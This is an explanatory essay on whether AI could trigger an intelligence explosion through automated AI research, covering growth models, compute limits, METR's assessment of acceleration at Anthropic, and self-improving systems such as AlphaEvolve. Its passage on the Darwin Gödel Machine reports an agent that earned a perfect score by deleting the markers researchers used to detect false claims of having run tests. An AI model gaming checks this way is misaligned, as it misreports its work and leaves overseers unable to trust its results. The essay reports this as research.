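Yudkowsky weakened the first premise. Around 2001 he described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code. It wouldn't have to match people at everything, as long as it was good enough at AI design to make itself better at AI design. Today's language models don't fit this description well, because their abilities are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to edit by hand. A language model that does AI research has to improve the code, data and methods for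 training the next model, as its makers do.

Deutsch would deny the first premise, because he thought general AI had to wait for progress in philosophy. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, doubted that AI would soon reach even the ability a seed AI needs. In 2025 he said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI was very far from doing fairly simple software engineering by itself, and that automating all of AI research would be "dramatically, vastly more difficult". AI systems have since learned to do a good deal of software engineering, but he may still be right that automating all of AI research is vastly harder.

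Other critics deny the third premise. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that something eventually limits every feedback loop. For example, a fitter species has a larger population, which produces more useful mutations, and evolution even improves its own mechanisms, but life has not exploded in this way. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects AI to improve itself without people at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

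Chalmers allowed "soon" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if progress never sped up. Economists have a model for studying whether it would speed up.

### Research effort against harder ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, it can be written as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

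A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, developers can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. The left side is the growth rate of A, L is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

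If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, new ideas become harder to find each time the software doubles in efficiency, which cuts the growth rate by about 29%. To keep up the pace, a company that relies on people has to increase its research effort by about 78% with each doubling.

If AI does the research, the company gets the extra effort without hiring anybody. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort rises by 100%, which is more than the 78% needed to keep up the pace, so progress speeds up. If λ is only 0.4, the company needs about 138% more effort to keep up the pace but still gets only 100%, so progress slows down.

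In general, if L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ/β is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which gives these results if the first doubling takes a year:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 7% less | 7% more |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
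| Time for the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would take about 15 years in total, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after that time. Software would reach some limit first. In this example, it might do so before progress sped up much, because software would have to become ten billion times as efficient for progress to become ten times as fast.

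*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that this model describes an explosion in labour. It counts how many AI researchers the computers can run, but doesn't allow for the researchers becoming more intelligent. A company could work on both the number of researchers and their intelligence, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### How long each round takes

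The formula also treats improvement as continuous, as if an idea for better software could speed up research immediately. In practice, developers first have to test the idea, train a model with it and start using the model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. If each generation takes three months, there can be only four a year. The gains per generation might still grow enormously, but he expects the acceleration to end once developers can't shorten the cycle any further. Some improvements, such as faster code for running a finished model, don't need a new training run and can take effect much sooner.

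Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model that resembles the spread of a disease. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person, and research feeds on itself if each gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation. Burtsev's reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here a is how much a small gain in ability would raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. Suppose each step up in ability could make research 20% more productive but makes further progress 8% harder. If half the benefit survives, ℛ is 0.5 × 20 / 8 = 1.25. If human reviewers can't keep up and only 30% survives, ℛ falls to 0.75 and gains shrink from one generation to the next.

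In Burtsev's simplest model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing ℛ. Progress can therefore be fast while ℛ is below 1, and it can look ordinary for a while after ℛ passes 1. This makes it hard to settle a disagreement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes in its report on a July 2025 workshop. Some observers take the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

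The delay also limits how fast gains can compound. If ℛ is 1.5 and each generation takes six months, a gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many researchers the company runs. Because companies learn from one another, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold before any single company does. For example, if two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work plus 0.4 from what they learn from the other, together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, even though neither could sustain an acceleration alone.

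### The work that remains

AI that does most of a researcher's job speeds up research less than one might expect. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80% of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days, the rest still takes 20, and the project as a whole goes 3.6 times faster:

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

Even if AI did its 80% of the work instantly, the project would go only five times faster. The remaining work also weakens the feedback loop. If AI's speed at its share doubles again, the whole project speeds up by only about 17%, far short of the 78% needed in the accelerating example. People could move to the unautomated work or find ways to need less of it, so the limit isn't fixed. But the simple growth model, in which effort doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, applies only once AI can do practically all of the research.

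AI is also likely to help most where results are easy to check, and it may exhaust those improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the short programs that carry out a network's basic calculations on a chip. If the kernels already run at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, nobody can make them more than twice as fast. Progress would therefore speed up and then stall until AI also learned to improve the other parts of the system.

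AI might also get rapidly better at AI research and similar work without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might then solve long-standing problems in mathematics while progress elsewhere remained slow.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

AI research requires computers for experiments as well as for running the AI systems that help with it. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model. If AI gave the company a hundred times as many researchers, they would all have to share the same computers.

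How much the extra researchers would achieve depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula like

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}N^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where F is effective research effort, N is the number of researchers and E is the computing power for experiments, all set to 1 at the start. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is 2, a hundred times as many researchers with the same computing power achieve about 30 times as much. If it is 0.5, they achieve only about twice as much, and even a million times as many researchers would do no better than that.

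Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed with their relative prices. A company that can easily replace one with the other should use much more of whichever becomes cheaper.

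Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. In the basic version, researchers and computing power were good substitutes, with an elasticity well above 1. In the other, they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do, and the elasticity came out close to zero, meaning extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

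The two versions differ on whether experiments on small models, which use little compute, reliably show what will help a large one. If they do, many AI researchers can get a lot out of a fixed supply of chips. Scaling laws give some reason to think they do, since developers use small models to predict how well large ones will perform. But some ideas help small models and not large ones, or the reverse.

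The usefulness of a new idea may also depend on how much computing power is available. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that software efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help mainly in larger runs, software progress will slow when the supply of chips stops growing, even with unlimited researchers. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and that they might find other methods if they had to work with the chips they already had.

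AI could also help produce more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research nonprofit Forethought, distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Even if software alone can't sustain an acceleration, software and better chip technology together might, and building more chip factories would make it more likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* adds an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output funds more research. The chip and economic loops can compensate for diminishing returns in software, but they are slower because chip factories take years to build. Power supplies and local opposition to data centres could slow them further.

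### Estimates for a fully automated laboratory

Researchers can estimate λ/β by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If progress is steady, the growth in effort must offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort equals λ/β. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, λ/β is 1.5.

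Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gathered evidence on software progress from several areas of AI and computer science and measured effort by the number of human researchers. Forethought concludes from such evidence that progress would more likely than not accelerate after full automation.

Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that the acceleration would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Davidson has also said that capabilities could leap a thousandfold within a year. In the growth model's accelerating example, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, or ten doublings, took 7.5 years.

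The most prominent estimate appeared on 28 September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to 董's article *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, they cite studies of three areas of AI research that put the return to research effort at about 1.2 to 1.9. They also estimate that if AI matched the best human researchers and cost about as much to run as current models, a leading company, which now has a few thousand researchers, could run the equivalent of millions of the best ones on its existing computers.

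By one calculation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI research becomes fully automated and returns stay this high.

A ratio above 1 isn't enough to produce this. In the growth model, the time until progress is ten times as fast is

$$t = \frac{0.9}{g\,(\lambda - \beta)}$$

where g is the growth rate at the start. If efficiency starts out tripling every year, g is about 1.1. With λ − β at 0.1, as in the accelerating example, it takes about eight years to reach a tenfold pace, and with λ − β at 0.5 it takes about 1.6 years. A forecast of a year and a half therefore requires returns well above the threshold or a much faster start, which millions of extra researchers might provide.

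The 22 authors acknowledge that productivity gains so far have not clearly passed the threshold for an intelligence explosion. They note that training a leading model can take three months or more, and that adding AI researchers would not shorten this by much. They also list shortages of chips and data and the growing difficulty of finding ideas as obstacles. But they expect full automation to be a practical question soon. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* that they think AI could, within two years, automate most research projects that take people months.

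### Estimates for the loop as it is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop as it exists today, with people still doing much of the work. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself without more staff or chips is

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here r is the return to research effort, and e is how much each index point adds to that effort. The 6.5 comes from past models and means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

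They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To keep up the pace, each doubling of efficiency then has to double research effort. Since a doubling of efficiency adds only about 4.5 points, each point has to add roughly 15% to research effort.

To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. A year later, Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain compounds at about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

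Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But the 9% is an average, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. They note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The conclusion also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort still only triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. Two members of the group, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

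Naam's estimate is much lower. In a September 2026 essay, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He gives more weight to real research than to benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI's models could do the company's own research tasks without help about 80% of the time only when the tasks were short enough for a person to do in about 15 minutes. A rule of thumb based on benchmark scores would have put this limit at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. He acknowledges that the two kinds of task differ and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

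### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from describing different situations. Forethought and the 22 authors ask what would happen after AI takes over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues measure today's loop, in which people still do part of the work. That human work slows the rest, so returns to research could be high enough for an explosion after full automation even though today's loop is too weak for one.

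Assessments of the present loop depend heavily on how much AI helps researchers. If researchers had become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, rather than four times, Cunningham and colleagues' formula would put the loop 5 to 10 times below the threshold, which is Naam's figure. In a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026, people estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable, and even an accurate figure for one person's output wouldn't show how much faster a whole laboratory makes progress.

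The estimates for a fully automated laboratory have a different weakness. Staff and computing power at the leading companies have both grown about threefold a year, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Full automation would suddenly multiply the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed nearly the same, which no leading AI company has experienced.

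## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

No leading AI company has automated all of its research, but Anthropic uses AI for so much of it that its models seem to be improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the nonprofit published on 5 November after eleven weeks inside the company. People still direct the research. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version of the report.

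### What METR could see

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). It includes:

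- test scores for unreleased models
- records of how much more efficient training had become
- figures for staff, computing power and spending on AI agents
- counts of the code that teams had written
- internal documents about research AI had done by itself

METR also interviewed about fifteen people. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

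### Two years of progress in one

METR estimates that in October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

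The public can't see much of the speed-up. METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a 1.7-times speed-up, and METR got a higher figure because it added the newer models. Mowshowitz points out that one can still argue from the released models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

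The confidence interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for METR's choices in analysing them. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied those choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, although almost all were near 2. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its earlier progress is a poor baseline. Or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's models look weaker than they are.

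The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the index normally rises 10 points a year but rose 19 points in the past year. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the other 14 are only 1.4 times the normal yearly rise.

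METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. This doesn't refute Ord, because computing power can grow steadily over several years but reach the models in a few large steps, and a year that includes one of those steps will look unusually fast. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, has a better reply to Ord. He says METR based its conclusion mainly on other analysis, and the test scores are only the part that Anthropic let it publish.

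The estimate also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The index can also understate the speedup. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, even though in the same period AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

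### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR called the figure uncertain. AI alone would then have made progress 1.8 times as fast if the overall pace has doubled, or about 1.24 times as fast if the true speed-up is only 1.3 times.

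Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is missing from the public report. What remains is partly a process of elimination. 80,000 Hours explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up in late 2025, but they don't account for how long it has lasted. The timing also fits, since progress picked up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But this is weak evidence, because a company that adopts a useful tool may be changing other things in the same months.

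Anthropic's researchers say that AI helps them a great deal. One told METR that colleagues find promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what people had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them.

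A figure of this size is nevertheless about what the doubling would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backward from the overall pace to how much faster the researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the report or see the unredacted version. Her calculation runs as follows:

1. Capabilities improve through better software and through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four with computing power still contributing one, software has to contribute three. Cotra estimates that software progress has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
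2. Software progress requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour as time goes on. Cotra's rough guess for the present is 10 times.

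She means that researchers get as much done in a day as they used to in ten. This is more than each would gain from having a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The second step assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data didn't settle whether they can. If they can't, part of the speed-up must have another cause. Cotra's 10 is close to the staff's 12, but she says her number could easily be substantially higher or lower, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. If she is right, however, the feedback loop is considerably stronger than estimates based on earlier models suggested.

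AI mostly works as an assistant in AI research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. Researchers told METR they were seeing early signs of such contributions in several parts of the process.

### Claude's share of the work

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's own index of research automation, which defines leading as carrying a piece of work from start to finish while people supervise. Claude itself produced most of the ratings, so the index depends partly on what Claude rates as leading.

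The share of research that AI leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds research up. If Claude led 26% of the work, measured by the time it would take people, and did it instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To reach Cotra's tenfold gain in labour, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before. Unless her estimate is far too high, most of the gain must come from work that people still lead with AI's help.

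The index is also consistent with METR's finding about the limits of unsupervised work. A laboratory has many routine jobs, such as finding out why a training run crashed or repeating an experiment with a different setting, so Claude could lead a quarter of all the work without making any of the most important discoveries.

Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The figures rose steeply from February to August, but companies are likely to hand over the easiest work first, so keeping up that pace would require AI to become good at progressively harder jobs.

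### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

One threshold in Anthropic's written policy on the dangers of more capable models concerns the pace of research. According to Cotra, meeting it requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that automated research plausibly be the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

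In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. That makes the claim narrowly true, but nobody can measure the speedup that precisely. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

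Anthropic still said in September that it had seen no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. This can be consistent with METR's estimate, because 80% of a doubling is a speed-up of 1.8 times, and because METR was describing October, when it had newer models to measure. But Cotra reads the policy as not requiring AI to account for the whole doubling, and she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

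In the week of METR's report, Cotra noted, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, a later filing said that the company had crossed it, based on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Crossing the threshold does not mean that Anthropic's AI can do the research alone. In an essay of 30 November, discussed in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote that AI still could not create the model that would replace it, though he thought this could soon change.

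### What outsiders can check

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

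His reasons are plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several reasonable interpretations, and its own team disagreed about parts of it. METR might have reached a different conclusion if Anthropic had shared the few items it withheld. Outsiders can use public data to partly test the comparison with other developers. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced by it.

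Some forecasters have changed their minds too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, now says he was seriously wrong. But he and other readers are mostly reacting to METR's conclusions, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

METR's forecast for the next year is its least certain conclusion. It saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months, but its understanding of these limits changed several times during the review.

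### OpenAI's research engineer

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" in AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches this level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they could do in 2024.

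A research engineer builds and runs experiments, usually ones that someone else chose. OpenAI's own researchers gave Codex limited credit for the ideas behind the model, which fits this description.

The next level, "Critical", is much more demanding. A model reaches it if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic corresponds to making the same progress in about half the time. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines, but it shows that a company could give all its researchers excellent assistants and still be a long way from a fivefold speed-up.

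### Two papers without a human researcher

An assistant can be very useful even if most of its ideas are bad, because the person using it discards the bad ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on entire research projects. They took research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not look up the human researchers' findings. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model credits.

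The AI systems did all the engineering and wrote two papers, but the original authors rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

Two papers are a very small sample. NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of submissions, so two typical submissions would both be rejected more than half the time (0.75² is about 56%). The original authors may have been stricter or more lenient than conference reviewers. They knew the questions unusually well, which made them good at spotting mistakes, but they may also have favored their own approach. Anthropic has since trained stronger models, including the unreleased ones that METR studied.

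Even so, the experiment fits METR's account of work inside Anthropic. A researcher who gets ten ideas from Claude can pursue the one that looks right and ignore the rest. An agent working alone has to choose for itself, and a wrong choice on the first day can waste the other five days.

### Loops that run on a score

AI has improved AI with little human help when a program could score each attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, starts with a working program and a test that scores it. Language models propose changes to the code, and the system runs each new version and keeps the promising ones as starting points for further changes. This is a kind of artificial evolution in which a language model's informed guesses replace random mutations.

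AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from Volker Strassen's 1969 work, took 49. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing power.

AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini, the family of language models it runs on, by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% gain in speed saves about 19% of the kernel's running time, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training. If every generation of Gemini yielded another 1%, it would take about 70 generations to double the speed of training. DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of improvement takes months.

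The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jeff Clune and colleagues presented the same month, comes closer to the old idea of a program that rewrites itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine" in 2003 that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for a complicated program, so Clune's group replaced them with tests. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tries the new version on programming problems and stores working versions in an archive that later rounds can start from.

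After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. It had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files and learned to generate several solutions and pick the best. Some of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so a system that kept only the best agent so far would not have found it. Versions of the experiment performed worse without the archive of earlier agents, or when the part that makes the changes could not improve.

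The agent changed only the program that controlled how the language model was used. The model itself stayed the same, which limits how much a better program can improve the results. To go further, the agent would have had to train a new model, which costs far more to try and takes far longer to score.

The test was also easy to cheat. In another run, the researchers used the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

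## Can systems trained on human work supply a missing idea?

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved programs that people already knew how to write and test. The strong form of the final leap asks AI for an idea that people could not find, and critics consider this hope circular. They reason that:

1. General intelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had.
2. Systems trained on human work can do what that work contains, and things close to it.
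3. People have looked for the idea for seventy years, so it probably isn't close to anything they have written.
4. So these systems won't find it. Saying "AI will find it" only replaces the question of how to build intelligence with the question of how to build something that can discover how.

Asking AI to supply what it lacks may be circular, depending on what it lacks. A colour-blind scientist can discover how colour vision works, because the research doesn't require seeing colours. But if AI lacks the ability to come up with new ideas, it can't use that ability to find what is missing.

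Supporters of the plan can answer the argument in three ways. They can say that no idea is missing and that they expect more of the same training to be enough. They can say that they expect the idea, like most discoveries, to combine known parts, and that nobody has read widely enough to put them together. Or they can point out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so a search that tries enough variants and reliably recognizes success might find the idea too.

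### What LeCun, Chollet and Byrnes think is missing

Yann LeCun, who left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, thinks AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that next-token prediction works because a model can assign a probability to every possible next token. It can't do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail in a frame is unpredictable anyway. Scientists deal with this problem by choosing a description that leaves such detail out. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

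LeCun wants networks to learn such descriptions by themselves and make predictions in those terms. A system could then plan by searching for actions that it predicts would reach a goal. He says a pure language model does no such search, and he considers generating many answers and keeping the best a very primitive version of it.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of adaptability, describes a trained network in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* as a curve fitted to data, and therefore a kind of static database. In his view, it can look up and blend what it has stored, but it can't put together a new program for a new situation. For example, in the months after its release, ChatGPT said that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the trick question in which the weights are equal. Chollet also argues that a network would need thousands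 or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few.

Steven Byrnes thinks the gap is in how AI learns. In his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom", he argues that the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. People developed language, science and industry with no older civilization to copy, while language models got most of their ability from what people wrote. A mathematician who invents a new field can spend years getting better at it, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it can keep what it figures out only as notes.

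If Chollet is right, the objection is very strong, because an unknown idea is the kind of novelty he says these models can't handle. The objection is just as strong if machines can't create explanations, as Deutsch thought. LeCun's gap is less of an obstacle. A system that is bad at predicting video might still be good at the mathematics of learning, and so find a better way to train video models. Byrnes's gap matters if the discovery would take years of accumulated learning that notes can't replace.

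### New games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests Chollet's claim fairly directly. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trying things what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The foundation reported these scores for AI:

| Date | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
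| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The set-up, or harness, is the program that connects the model to the game. It passes each screen to the model, returns the model's moves and determines how much of the earlier game the model still sees. The foundation considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies. The same model scored 37 points higher with features OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view. This is some evidence that good notes can make up for fixed weights, at least for the length of a game.

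Chollet wrote that a language model is "helpless" when it meets something with no direct equivalent in its training data. That no longer describes the leading systems well. But developers had known the format for six months and could train on similar games, so the games were less novel than in March. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

The jump also supports the view that no idea is missing, since it came without any publicly known breakthrough. This evidence is limited because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models, so Astra may depend on ideas that outsiders haven't seen.

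### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

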